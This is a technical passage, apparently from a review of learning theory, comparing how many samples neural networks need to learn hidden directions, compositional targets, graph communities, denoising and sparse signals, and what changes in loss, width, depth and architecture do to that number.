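The best γ is about d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Two copies of the same neuron have an overlap of about γ² from the direction they share and about 1/√d by chance. As long as γ² stays below 1/√d, averaging removes nearly as much noise as it would with completely random copies. A smaller γ would discard more of what the neuron has already learned.

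The activation must be "high-pass", meaning its lowest Hermite degree is s, because lower degrees would bring back noise that averaging cannot remove. One choice is the degree-s Hermite polynomial, which requires knowing s but not the link function. A randomly chosen loss supplies a suitable T. Sample reuse fits the same framework and works for polynomials, but it is not guaranteed to reach the best rate when s is 3 or more, because the shift in the projection introduces lower degrees.

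With batches of about max(d, d^(s/2)) samples, a constant fraction of the neurons reach a correlation that tends to one after order log d iterations. The total number of samples is therefore d^(s/2) up to logarithms, which matches the statistical-query lower bound for every s. In the analysis, the correlation first grows by a constant factor per iteration. For s of 3 or more, growth speeds up once the correlation passes d^(−1/4). Near the end, each iteration with a step size of 3 divides the remaining error by about four.

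The procedure in the theorem takes a lot of computation. It uses about d^((s+1)/2) copies of each neuron and about d^(s+1/2) gradient evaluations in total. For s = 4, that is about d^4.5 gradient evaluations, while the partial-trace estimator takes about d³ elementary operations.

Chen and colleagues used this algorithm in their experiment on y = z² exp(−z²), for which s = 4. They added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 to the labels and used 15 neurons, the fourth Hermite polynomial as activation, 500 copies per neuron and 24 iterations. They left the labels untransformed, since no transformation lowers the exponent here. They did 25 runs at each point on a grid of 40 values of d from 32 to 499 and 30 values of n from 5,000 to 3 million. Along lines of equal accuracy, the slopes of log n against log d were between 1.82 and 1.97, close to s/2 = 2.

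Based on the fitted lines, the network needed about 480,000 samples per batch, or 48d², to reach an average correlation of 0.6 at d = 100. The algorithm draws a fresh batch in each of its 24 iterations, so the total is about 1,150d². By the partial-trace formula, weak recovery takes about 16d² samples with the same noise and the mean label subtracted. The two criteria differ somewhat, but the network still needs dozens of times more data, even though both methods scale as d².

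### When the hidden vector is sparse

If only k of the d entries of θ are nonzero, with k much smaller than √d, a version of the same algorithm needs about k^s samples instead of d^(s/2), up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for statistical-query methods.

Perturbing the weights with random vectors that, like θ, have k nonzero entries would increase the required number of samples by a factor of d/k². Two random sets of k coordinates overlap with a probability of only about k²/d, so most perturbations would share no nonzero coordinates with θ.

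The algorithm instead uses d neurons and assigns one coordinate to each. All of a neuron's perturbations include its coordinate, so they all overlap with θ whenever that coordinate belongs to θ. The algorithm keeps the k largest entries of each neuron's averaged gradient and copies the resulting vector with the largest norm to all the other neurons, and two iterations are enough.

The logarithmic factors can outweigh this improvement at ordinary sizes. For d = 10,000, k = 20 and s = 2, k^s is 400, but the theorem multiplies this by (log k)⁶ log d. The required sample size is then about 2.7 million before any constant, far more than d. The analysis may well be pessimistic, but it does not show that the sparse version would save data in this case.

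### Learning several directions without losing the weak ones

When there are several hidden directions, a training procedure can find the strongest one and lose the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* how stopping at the right time avoids this. They train the first layer from tiny weights, so gradient descent again amounts to power iteration on the matrix D with T(y) = −ℓ′(y, 0).

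Suppose the largest signal eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is 1/K. Each step multiplies the noise by about √(d/n). A random start has a component of about 1/√d in each hidden direction, relative to its length, so after t steps the weakest component is about K^(−t)/√d while the noise is about (d/n)^(t/2). The weakest component exceeds the noise when

n > K² d^(1 + 1/t).

One step therefore needs about d² samples, two need d^1.5 and four need d^1.25. But each extra step shrinks the weakest component by a factor of K relative to the strongest. With K = 2, the ratio of strongest to weakest is about a million after 20 steps, and all neurons point in almost the same direction. Zhang and colleagues balance the two effects by stopping after about √(log d / log K) steps, which is four at d = 10,000 and K = 2. They then train the second layer on a separate data set, and the test error tends to zero.

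Their result goes further than the weak-recovery theorem of Montanari and Wang, because the network learns all the hidden directions and the link function, but it doesn't give the exact constant. The stated sample size, order d, omits factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of d. One of these is d^(2√(log K / log d)), which for K = 2 is about 160 at d = 10,000 and about 490 at d = 1,000,000.

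The main assumption is that D shows all the hidden directions at once, with eigenvalues of the same sign. This excludes link functions that a network has to learn in stages. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained four neurons with a cosine activation to learn the sum of two fourth Hermite polynomials, one for each hidden direction. With the squared loss, the correlation with the hidden directions stayed near zero even at δ = 80. With the Huber loss, it rose to near one at about δ = 20, for d = 200, 300 and 500. If these runs made many passes over the data, as the paper's other experiment did, then reusing data was not enough to make the squared loss work.

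### How close these procedures are to ordinary training

Ordinary training updates all layers together, passes over the data many times, and uses a standard activation and loss. Every theorem about these procedures changes several of those choices:

| Procedure | Samples for polynomial links of one projection | Main departures from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps per batch, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials* | d | Trains one layer at a time, uses polynomial activations with random coefficients, rescales the weights and moves them part of the way back |
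| Alternating SGD, Tsiolis and colleagues | d if squaring the label lowers its exponent to 1 or 2 | Updates the output weight first and resets it for each sample, uses polynomial activations, rescales the weights |
| Perturbed weights, Chen and colleagues | d | Fixes the second layer, uses a high-pass activation and a modified loss, averages over copies of each neuron |
| Early stopping, Zhang and colleagues | d, times a factor below any power of d | Starts from tiny weights, trains one layer at a time, uses weight decay that erases the old weights at every step |

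(The second column leaves out logarithms. The last row also requires that the loss makes the hidden direction visible in D.)

Some of these departures mainly simplify the proofs. Small or fixed output weights keep the network's output near zero, so the neurons do not influence each other. Training one layer at a time separates the search for θ from the fitting of the link function. Zhang and colleagues expect joint training to find a suitable stopping time by itself. As a partial check, they trained both layers together with Adam, a standard optimizer with adaptive step sizes, on a target with two hidden directions. The required exponent of d fell towards 1 as d grew. The test was relatively easy because the target was a weighted sum of two squares and the activation was quadratic.

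The high-pass activation is harder to dismiss because the noise reduction depends on it. GeLU and ReLU both contain a degree-1 part, which would add noise at every step when s is 3 or more. Fresh perturbations at every step are also unusual, but Chen and colleagues suspect that a wide enough random network may not need them. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) showed that adding noise to the weights during training and averaging the weights over time can imitate smoothing, and they conjectured that the randomness of minibatch SGD may be enough without added noise.

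If an existing network needs a sample size that grows as too high a power of d, the easiest experiment is to compare one pass with many passes over the same data, at several learning rates. If many passes help, reusing samples is probably supplying the missing function of the label. If they don't, changing the loss or explicitly transforming the labels is easier to try than perturbing the weights, unless s is 3 or more.

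In phase retrieval both exponents are 2, so a guarantee of order d samples, up to logarithms, adds little to what plain gradient descent already achieves. The GeLU neuron learns θ from about 6d samples. Because the theorems do not determine the constant factor, they do not show whether reuse, smoothing or early stopping would bring that number closer to d/2.

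## Changing the width or depth of the network

Adding neurons can lower the constant in phase retrieval without any change to the labels, the loss or the training procedure. Adding layers can lower the power of d for another kind of target, in which many hidden directions combine into a few features.

### Why extra neurons help

A single neuron's Hessian weights contain noise from its own projection v of each sample. A wide network's output averages over many neurons' projections, so most of its noise cancels.

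Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, analyzed this effect for quadratic activations. The label y is the average of k squared hidden projections, so k = 1 is phase retrieval. The network's output f is the average of m squared projections onto random weight vectors. Both k and m stay fixed as d grows. The loss is

(f − y)² / (2(a + y)),

where a > 0 is a constant. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same loss for one neuron.

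The Hessian now has md rows, and each sample enters it through an m × m matrix of weights. One eigenvalue of that matrix is proportional to (3f − y)/(a + y), and the other m − 1 are proportional to (f − y)/(a + y). A single neuron has only the first kind, and its output f = v² has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. With 100 neurons, the standard deviation of f is 0.14, and 99 of the 100 eigenvalues are of the second kind. In the wide limit f equals 1. After the usual change of sign, the weights become

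T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + a).

They depend only on the label. For phase retrieval, a = 0 gives the optimal preprocessing function 1 − 1/y, and a = √(2δ) − 1 gives Mondelli and Montanari's bounded version of it.

### The threshold at the start of training

The wide-limit threshold follows from the equations for a spectral method. The largest value of T is 1, and at λ = 1 the quantity r = T/(λ − T) is (y − 1)/(1 + a), exactly proportional to its ideal value. For phase retrieval, E[(z² − 1) r] is then 2/(1 + a). An eigenvalue separates from the bulk when this exceeds 1/δ, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. For k hidden directions, Annesi and colleagues obtained

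k(1 + a)/2,

which tends to k/2 as a tends to zero. This is the optimal weak-recovery threshold, 1/2 for phase retrieval, and the network reaches it without knowing k.

Averaging the Hessian of a single neuron over random weights would not work as well. The mean of 3v² is 3, so the weights become (y − 3)/(y + a), and the same calculation gives a threshold of (3 + a)/2. A wide network does better because it averages the output, and the term that produces the factor 3 affects only one in every m eigenvalues.

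For phase retrieval with a = 1, the equations of Annesi and colleagues give a threshold of 1.13 for one neuron, 1.02 for two, and 1.00 in the wide limit. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the second neuron. The remaining factor of two above the optimal threshold comes from the loss, so widening the network can't remove it.

Extra width can also hurt slightly. At a = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.72 for six neurons but 0.75 in the wide limit. Expanding the threshold for large m shows that it rises slightly with width whenever a is below 1.

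Width also changes the type of transition. In an ordinary outlier transition, the eigenvector's correlation with θ grows continuously from zero, but in a wide enough network it jumps. For phase retrieval in the wide limit, Lu and Li's formula gives a jump of √(a/(a + 5)), or 0.41 for a = 1.

The jump occurs because the density of eigenvalues fades out very gradually at the edge of the bulk. A matrix of ordinary size has almost no eigenvalues in this thin tail, so its bulk ends early and the informative eigenvalue can stand out below the predicted threshold. Annesi and colleagues estimate that the edge is off by about 1/log d, compared with d^(−2/3) at an ordinary transition. Ignoring constants, these errors are 0.14 and 0.01 at d = 1,000. The δ at which they extrapolated that the eigenvector would lose all correlation with θ always fell with width, so the small rises in the limiting threshold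 may never show up in practice.

All these thresholds describe the Hessian at random weights. For one neuron with a = 1, the threshold rises from 1.13 at the start to about 6.55 late in training. Annesi and colleagues leave open how width affects the late-training value.

### Trained networks with several neurons

The evidence on trained networks comes from simulations by Montanari and Wang, who repeated their GeLU experiment on phase retrieval with 2, 3, 5 and 10 neurons. They counted a run as a success if its best neuron reached a correlation of 1/2 with θ. With five neurons, the transition was near δ = 3.5, compared with about 6 for one neuron. That is over 40% fewer samples, but still seven times the optimum.

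The Hessian suggests a reason. The term ℓ″σ′², which makes a single neuron's curvature less informative, contributes only order 1/m to the lowest eigenvalues in a wide network. What remains for neuron j is

ℓ′(y, f) σ″(vⱼ).

With a quadratic activation, σ″ is constant, so only the label and the output matter. For GeLU, σ″ is 0.80 at v = 0, falls to zero at |v| = 1.41, and is negative beyond that, so each neuron's own projection still adds noise however wide the network is.

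In a second experiment, Montanari and Wang let the width grow with the dimension, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200. The transition moved slightly to the right. The step size may explain part of the shift. The output is an average over neurons, so with a fixed step size, each neuron in a 12-neuron network moves a third as far per step as each neuron in a 4-neuron network. If these runs kept the earlier limit of 1,000 steps, the larger networks effectively had less training.

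It is unknown whether the threshold keeps falling as width increases. Montanari and Wang found it too computationally demanding to check their wide-network thresholds numerically, and their simulations stop at about ten neurons. The outcome is also hard to predict because a wide network starts with better curvature, but overfitting may make that curvature less informative, as it seems to for a single neuron.

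### Targets that reward depth

Two-layer networks can already learn targets with a few hidden directions from about d samples in most cases. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such targets are a poor test of what depth can do. The known advantages of depth are for compositions, where the label is a simple function of a feature that is itself a complicated function of the input.

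In an early example, the label is g(xᵀAx), where A is a d × d matrix and g is a polynomial. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) showed that a three-layer network can learn the quadratic feature first, and that g then does not change how the required number of samples scales with d. In earlier guarantees for two-layer networks, that number was a power of d that grew with the degree of g. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) extended the idea to inner polynomials of any degree k, which need about d^k samples. A kernel method, which fits a linear combination of fixed nonlinear features, needs about d^(kq) samples when the outer polynomial has degree q. With k = 2 and q = 3, the kernel method needs about d⁶ samples and the three-layer network needs about d².

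### How a third layer saves samples

Dandi and colleagues studied a case in which the first layer also has to learn. Their main example has √d perpendicular hidden directions, so there are 100 when d = 10,000. The label is tanh(h), where h is a sum over these directions divided by the square root of their number. Each term in the sum is the polynomial He₂ + He₃ applied to the projection onto one direction, multiplied by a random coefficient. Learning proceeds in three stages.

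1. The first layer finds the hidden directions. The label rises with h, so it correlates with the He₂ part of each projection. The spectral matrix D, with the raw label as weight, therefore has 100 signal eigenvalues, each of order 1/√100 because of the division in h. The noise is of order √(d/n), so the signal stands out once n exceeds about 100d, or one million. The problem then has 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.
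2. The second layer finds h, a cubic polynomial in the 100 projections. Fitting such a polynomial takes about 100³ samples, again one million. The fit recovers h because h is a sum of many small independent terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian. In the Hermite expansion of tanh(h), the first term is proportional to h. The next has degree 3 in h and consists mainly of products of three different terms, so it has degree at least 6 in the projections and a cubic fit does not pick it up.
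3. The last layer fits tanh, a function of one variable. The number of samples this takes hardly depends on d.

A two-layer network can complete the first stage and fit the cubic polynomial, but it has no further layer to apply tanh to the result, so it has to build the rest of the function from polynomials of degree 6 and higher in the 100 projections.

| Method | Samples at d = 10,000 | Part of the target learned |
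|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | Quadratic part |
| Two layers | 10⁶ | Best cubic approximation, proportional to h |
| Two layers | 10¹² | Next part, of degree 6 |
| Three layers | 10⁶ | All of tanh(h) |

(The table ignores constant factors.)

In general, with d^ε hidden directions and an inner polynomial of degree k, the first stage needs about d^(1+ε) samples and the second about d^(kε). Dandi and colleagues proved this for a three-layer network trained one layer at a time, with equal coefficients in h and further conditions on the outer function and the activation. Their algorithm trains the second layer with a single large gradient step, corrected for the correlations between the first layer's outputs. Without this correction, the second stage would need about d^(2kε) samples, or d³ in the example, and the advantage over two layers would disappear.

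The simulations used ordinary minibatch gradient descent on a steeper version of the target, tanh(3h). The three-layer network began to learn at about d^1.5 samples and reached a lower error than the best possible two-layer network in this range. The difference is substantial because the best multiple of h leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the variance in tanh(3h) unexplained. Training all three layers jointly also reduced the dimension in stages, although the theorem does not cover that case.

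The hidden features can also be quadratic from the start. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, considered a label that is a quadratic function of d^ε random quadratic features. They replaced gradient descent with a spectral method at each layer. At the first layer, the method acts on all pairwise products of the input coordinates. They predict that this takes d^(2+ε) samples, compared with d⁴ for kernel methods. At d = 100 with ten features, that is 100,000 samples instead of 100 million. The prediction depends on a conjecture that the spectral method recovers the first layer's features. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell near the predicted sample size.

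### Constant and logarithmic depth

Some targets need more than three layers. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) found targets that a network can learn efficiently if its depth grows as log d, but that no fixed-depth network in a broad class can even approximate.

Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1, where d is a power of two. The target function multiplies the coordinates in pairs, multiplies those products in pairs, and continues until one product of all d coordinates remains. It then takes a weighted sum of all these products, in which each level of pairing contributes the same variance. At d = 1,024, there are ten levels and 1,023 products.

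To prove the lower bound, Ren and colleagues replaced each activation with a polynomial that matches it over the usual range of its inputs. With a fixed number of layers, the network is then close to a polynomial of degree well below √d. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √d or more coordinates, which such a polynomial cannot reproduce. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/4 for a target of variance 1. The bound covers smooth activations such as tanh and GeLU but not ReLU. It also assumes that the width is polynomial in d and that the weight matrices do not stretch any vector by more than a small power of d.

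The deep network succeeds by building each level from the one before. Its first layer tests every pair of coordinates and keeps the products that correlate with the label. The next layer tests pairs drawn from those products and the original coordinates, and so on. At d = 1,024, each layer tests about two million candidates, while a direct search for just the four-coordinate products would test about 46 billion. The method works only if the label includes the lower-level products. If the label were only the product of all 1,024 coordinates, no pair would correlate with it and the first layer would have no products to keep.

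This learner is very different from an ordinary network. Its layers explicitly multiply their inputs and discard the products with small weights. It trains the layers one at a time, and the weights within each layer one at a time. Ren and colleagues showed how to convert the trained result into a standard network with two more layers, but it is not known whether gradient descent on that network would find the same solution. The number of samples required is polynomial but very large, with a stated bound that grows as about d¹⁰ for this target.

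### Deciding whether to try width or depth

If the gap is a power of d and the target has only a few hidden directions, changing the loss or reusing samples is a more promising first choice than changing the network's width or depth, because the limits on correlational queries hold for any architecture.

When the gap is a constant factor, as in phase retrieval, testing width takes little compute. One test is to train networks with 1, 2, 5 and 10 neurons on the same data sets, multiplying the step size by the width so that each neuron moves at a comparable speed. If the midpoint of the success curve has stopped falling by ten neurons, the next step is to change the loss. The Hessian's lowest eigenvectors at a random start are also worth computing for each width. If extra neurons improve the curvature there but not the trained threshold, overfitting is probably cancelling the benefit, and a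 better start may help more than further width.

Depth is worth trying when the label depends on many directions through a few features. One sign of this is that the number of eigenvalues outside the bulk of D keeps growing as more data arrive. A more direct test is to take a two-layer network whose error has levelled off, group held-out samples by its prediction, and plot the average label in each group. In the tanh example, the prediction is proportional to h, so the plot shows the tanh curve, which a third layer could fit with almost no extra samples. If the plot is a straight line of slope one, no function of the prediction alone would be more accurate. The test only works if the network has learned something, because a prediction uncorrelated with the label gives a flat plot whether or not depth would help.

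## Building the structure of the problem into the network

Making a network wider or deeper does not tailor it to the problem. In some problems, the best algorithm relies on a particular operation that a generic network cannot express, or that training does not find. Adding that operation to the network can recover most of the lost performance. Such operations include a walk along the edges of a graph, a direct path from input to output, and a function that pushes small values to zero.

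### Finding communities in a graph

Community detection is the task of recovering hidden groups of nodes in a graph from its edges. The standard model, the stochastic block model, divides n nodes at random into two groups. It joins two nodes with probability a/n if they share a group and b/n otherwise. A node has c = (a + b)/2 neighbours on average, and γ = (a − b)/(a + b) measures how strongly an edge indicates that its two nodes share a group.

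Suppose every node carries a weak hint about its own group. About cᵏ nodes lie at distance k from a given node. Among them, members of its own group outnumber the others by about (γc)ᵏ on average, while random fluctuations are of order c^(k/2). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore κ^(k/2), where

κ = γ²c = (a − b)² / (2(a + b)).

Distant nodes are jointly more informative than near ones when κ is above 1, but their information fades with distance when κ is below 1. The value κ = 1 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold. In a large graph with two groups, belief propagation, the message-passing algorithm from which AMP derives, beats guessing above this threshold, and no method does below it. For example, κ is 1.33 when a = 5 and b = 1, but only 0.33 when a = 4 and b = 2, although nodes have three neighbours on average in both cases.

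A natural spectral method uses the adjacency matrix, whose entries are 1 for joined pairs and 0 otherwise. It fails on large sparse graphs because of nodes with many neighbours. A signal can pass from such a hub to a neighbour and straight back, which reinforces the signal at the hub. A hub with m neighbours makes the largest eigenvalue at least √m. The largest m grows with n, so the hubs' eigenvalues eventually exceed γc, the eigenvalue that corresponds to the communities.

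The non-backtracking operator keeps a signal from returning immediately to the node it came from. It acts on directed edges instead of nodes, and passes a signal from the edge i→j to every edge that leaves j except the one back to i. *Supervised Community Detection with Line Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Bruna, 2017) builds this operator into a graph neural network, where each layer updates a node's values from those of its neighbours, using the same weights at every node. The paper adds a second network that runs on the directed edges, and the two networks exchange values at every layer.

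They trained 30-layer networks on 6,000 random graphs of 1,000 nodes with known groups. The groups differ from graph to graph, so the network learns a method of estimation, whereas the neurons in phase retrieval learn one hidden vector. With two groups, the network matched belief propagation down to the detection threshold, but so did a version without the non-backtracking operator and even one without nonlinear activations. Those simpler networks could combine the adjacency matrix with each node's degree, which is enough to imitate a spectral approximation of belief propagation. An attention-based graph network of the same depth, whose layers lacked the degrees, did worse.

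The operator made more difference when there were five groups and edges ran only between different groups. The score in this experiment is the overlap, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect answer.

| Method | Overlap, five groups, n = 400 |
|---|---|
| Network with the non-backtracking operator | 0.207 |
| Network without it | 0.170 |
| Attention-based graph network | 0.164 |
| Belief propagation | 0.144 |

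In this setting the Kesten–Stigum threshold is 16 neighbours per node, and the graphs had about 14.5. Belief propagation should therefore fail as n grows, although detection remains possible in principle. The network's advantage does not yet show that it beats the algorithmic threshold. Belief propagation still scores above zero at n = 400, so the graphs are too small to show the asymptotic behaviour. The score also uses the best of 120 ways of matching the group names, which by a rough calculation gives random guesses about 0.06. Chen and colleagues warn that the advantage may vanish in larger graphs.

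### When more message-passing layers help

Each layer of a graph network lets a node use information from one step further away, so κ should determine how many layers are worthwhile. In *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, Baranwal (2026) proved this for a fixed rule that a graph network can implement. Every node has a feature that gives noisy information about its group. The rule converts each feature into evidence, shrinks that evidence by a factor of about γ per step of distance, and adds up the results.

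In simulations with three neighbours per node on average, features alone gave an error of 0.274. The table shows how much the graph reduced it.

| | κ = 0.65 | κ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Best number of layers | 0.222 (2 layers) | 0.070 (4 layers) |
| 6 layers | 0.237 | 0.075 |
| Belief propagation, 6 layers | 0.214 | 0.049 |

Below the threshold, two layers provide nearly all the benefit. The probability that one more layer changes the answer falls roughly as κ^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is the number of layers. Above the threshold, adding layers helps far more, but it cannot improve the estimates for the roughly 5% of nodes that have no neighbours.

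The rule gets slightly worse after its best depth because it treats the evidence from different nodes as independent. Two distant nodes reached through the same neighbour are correlated, so the rule counts part of their evidence twice. Belief propagation combines the evidence at each intermediate node before passing it on, so extra layers never make it less accurate. The remaining gap between the rule and belief propagation is 0.023 to 0.026 at six layers.

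The threshold is hard to see in practice when κ is close to 1. For κ between 0.95 and 1.05, the error curves over eight layers had the same shape on both sides of the threshold. The proof for κ above 1 is weak because its error bound only becomes meaningful above κ = 17. The evidence at κ = 2.25 comes from simulation. Since Baranwal did not train the rule, the results concern the information available to a network of a given depth, not what a network would learn through training.

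### Oversmoothing and skip connections

Many trained graph networks get worse with depth for a different reason, oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging over neighbours makes the nodes' values more and more alike. In *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025) calculated its effect exactly for a simple network on a dense graph. Each node has a group and a long vector of features, and the training data include the groups of a tenth of the nodes. The network projects the features onto one trained weight vector and then applies K graph convolutions, each of which replaces a node's value with a weighted sum over the graph. A skip connection adds a multiple of the node's previous value at each step.

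Let λ measure the strength of the signal in the graph. For large λ, the lowest possible error falls roughly as exp(−λ²). With one convolution, the network's error falls no faster than roughly exp(−λ²/2), so when the best method errs on one node in 10,000, the network errs on about one in 100. Two convolutions remove the loss, provided the network first averages the edges from i to j and from j to i, which in this model are separate noisy measurements of whether the two nodes belong together. Averaging them raises λ by a factor of √2. Without this step, even a deep network stays at half the optimal rate.

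At moderate λ, more than two convolutions help, but only if the skip connections are strong enough. If their strength stays fixed while K grows, the output stops depending on the features and tends to the leading eigenvector of the graph's matrix. Above the outlier transition at λ = 1, the accuracy of that eigenvector is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below √(λ² − 1), which is 87% at λ = 1.5. Below the transition, at λ = 0.7, the accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, even when the features are informative.

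The remedy is to increase the strength of the skip connections in proportion to the number of convolutions, K. Each convolution then makes only a small change, and the network acts like diffusion over the graph for a finite time. The network uses only the features if this time is too short, and only the graph if it is too long. With the best time, accuracy rose with K in every case Duranthon and Zdeborová computed, and about 16 convolutions were usually enough to get close to the limit.

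After both changes, the network was within a few percentage points of the optimal accuracy over most of the range studied. A larger gap remains when the graph is weak and the features are strong. In that case, the best method finds clusters in the features of all nodes, including those without labels, while the network learns from features only through the labelled tenth of nodes. Adding more convolutions doesn't help with this. These results rely on the replica method, and simulations with 10,000 nodes agreed with them.

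### A direct path through a denoising network

A skip connection has an even larger effect when the output is as long as the input. In denoising, the network receives a corrupted version of a d-dimensional vector x,

x̃ = √(1 − v) x + √v · noise,

and has to return x. An autoencoder does this by compressing the input to a few numbers and expanding them again. If it has only a few hidden neurons, its output always lies in the space spanned by their few weight vectors. It therefore loses everything specific to an individual input outside that space.

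Cui and Zdeborová, in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders*, compared such a network with one that also adds b times its input to the output, where b is a single trainable number. Their main example has two clusters of data centred at μ and −μ, with variance 0.09 in each coordinate around the centres. Without the skip connection, the network did almost exactly as well as principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the direction of greatest variance. With the skip connection, the squared error per coordinate is lower by

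0.09² (1 − v) / (0.09(1 − v) + v).

At v = 0.1, the error per coordinate falls from 0.090 to 0.050, a total reduction of about 28 across the 700 coordinates in the simulations. On handwritten digits, the network without the skip connection turned a noisy 7 into an average 7, losing the original's horizontal bar.

Most of the improvement comes from the number b. What the neurons add is an improvement in the total error that does not grow with d, so it would be invisible in an error per coordinate. For two clusters, a short calculation gives the best possible denoiser. With S = 0.09(1 − v) + v, it is

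b x̃ + (v/S) μ tanh(√(1 − v) μ·x̃ / S).

The second term estimates which cluster x came from and shifts the output towards its centre. One tanh neuron with a skip connection has almost this form. However, the network that Cui and Zdeborová studied uses the same weight vector at the input and the output, while the formula uses √(1 − v) μ/S at the input and (v/S) μ at the output. These are equal only when v is about 0.62. More data does not remove this small mismatch, and in their calculations the error came close to the optimum at δ = 8 but did not converge to it exactly. Separate input and output weights would remove this restriction but would add parameters to estimate.

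With little data (δ = 1) and high noise, the full network did worse than multiplication by b alone, because the neuron overfitted. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the problem. The formulas again rely on the replica method and describe the global minimum of the training loss. Ordinary training with Adam reached the predicted errors.

### Why fully connected networks miss sparsity

A sparse vector has only a few nonzero entries, which should make it easier to find. A fully connected network with standard training can't take advantage of this, because nothing in it distinguishes the coordinate axes from any other set of perpendicular directions.

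To see why, suppose we rotate every training input and every starting weight vector in the same way. The projections w·x don't change, so neither do the outputs, the errors or the slopes of the loss. Each gradient step adds a combination of inputs to the weights, so training produces the same weights as it would have without the rotation, but rotated. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation. If the inputs are also Gaussian, rotating a data set for the hidden vector θ gives an ordinary data set for the rotated θ. The chance of success is therefore the same for every direction of θ, and a sparse θ is exactly as hard to estimate as a typical dense one.

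The disadvantage is clearest for noiseless linear labels, y = θ·x. When n is below d, the data give no information about the part of θ perpendicular to all the inputs. For a dense θ, the squared correlation of any estimate with θ is therefore at most about n/d on average, and by symmetry the same limit applies to the network when θ is sparse. If d = 10,000 and θ has k = 10 nonzero entries, the network's correlation is at most about 0.32 with 1,000 samples, and exact recovery takes 10,000. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values recovers such a vector from roughly 2k log(d/k) samples, which is about 140 here.

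In phase retrieval, the symmetry affects full recovery. However sparse θ is, no rotation-symmetric method can recover it fully below δ = 1.

Momentum, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and dropout of hidden neurons all preserve the symmetry. Adam breaks it because it rescales each coordinate separately. A penalty on absolute values also breaks it. Breaking the symmetry is necessary but not sufficient, because training also has to favour sparse solutions.

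**Diagonal parametrization** is one way to do that. It replaces each weight wᵢ by uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v, starting from uᵢ² = vᵢ² = β, where β is tiny. Let Gᵢ be the total downhill push on wᵢ during training, meaning minus its gradient added up over time. With very small steps, an ordinary weight that starts at zero ends at Gᵢ, while the new parametrization gives

wᵢ = 2β sinh(4Gᵢ).

Each coordinate now grows exponentially. With β equal to one millionth, when one coordinate reaches 1, another with half its growth rate has reached only 0.001. For linear labels, as β tends to zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, so the network gets the benefit of minimizing that sum without a penalty in the loss. A larger network can use the same idea by multiplying each input coordinate by a trainable gain that starts near zero.

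**Pruning** trains an ordinary network, removes the input coordinates with the smallest weights, and trains again on the rest. If the first estimate has correlation m with θ, each nonzero entry of θ contributes about m/√k to the estimate, and the largest noise entry is about √(2 log d / d). Pruning therefore works when m exceeds roughly √(2k log d / d), which is 0.14 in the example above. For linear labels, about 200 samples are enough to reach that correlation.

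But pruning can only refine an estimate that already contains some signal. In phase retrieval below the network threshold, the first network has a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01 here, and pruning would discard the wrong coordinates. A better first step is to test each coordinate by averaging T(y)(xᵢ² − 1) over the samples. This average is proportional to θᵢ², and it identifies the nonzero coordinates from on the order of k² log d samples. Ignoring constants, that is about 900 samples, while the best dense method needs 5,000. The perturbation training described earlier reaches a similar rate.

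### Autoencoders that ignore sparse data

Unlike the inputs in the argument above, sparse inputs have preferred axes, but training can still miss this structure. In *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a network that compresses a d-dimensional vector x to rd bits, with r at most 1. The encoder multiplies x by a trainable matrix B and keeps only the signs of the result. The decoder multiplies those signs by another trainable matrix. Each entry of x is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise Gaussian, with its variance set so that the average squared entry is 1.

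Gradient descent provably reaches an error of 1 − 2r/π per coordinate, whatever the value of p. Both the error and the path of the weights are the same as for dense Gaussian data. At a random start, each row of B mixes many entries of x, so every projection looks Gaussian regardless of how many entries are zero. Training then changes the lengths of B's principal axes but hardly turns them, so the rows never line up with individual coordinates. The proof covers a modified gradient descent that computes the best decoder at every step.

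For other kinds of data, the network can find the axes. It can learn either a random rotation or a direct copy of individual signs, and the copy is better when the average of |xᵢ| exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If the nonzero entries all have the same size and random signs, copying is better when more than about 64% of the entries are nonzero. When 90% are nonzero and the rate is nearly one bit per coordinate, copying gives an error of about 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the rotation. In simulations, training switched from one solution to the other near the predicted point. Below that point, where the data are sparser, the network learns the rotation, which does not exploit the sparsity.

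The decoder needs a step that accounts for small outputs probably being zeros. Kögler and colleagues proved that applying a suitable scalar function to each coordinate of the linear decoder's output lowers the error for sparse Gaussian data. In their analysis of the rotation solution, each output of the linear decoder, after rescaling, equals the true entry plus Gaussian noise of variance π/(2r) − 1, so the best function returns the average of the true entry given that noisy value. With a tenth of the entries nonzero and r close to 1, numerical integration gives an error of 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the linear decoder alone.

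A deeper decoder improves on this by feeding the cleaned estimate back and comparing it with the signs. Kögler and colleagues based its layers on RI-GAMP, a version of AMP for rotation-invariant matrices. Extra decoding layers give no improvement for dense Gaussian data, which suggests that the gain comes from matching the decoder to the sparsity rather than from depth itself.

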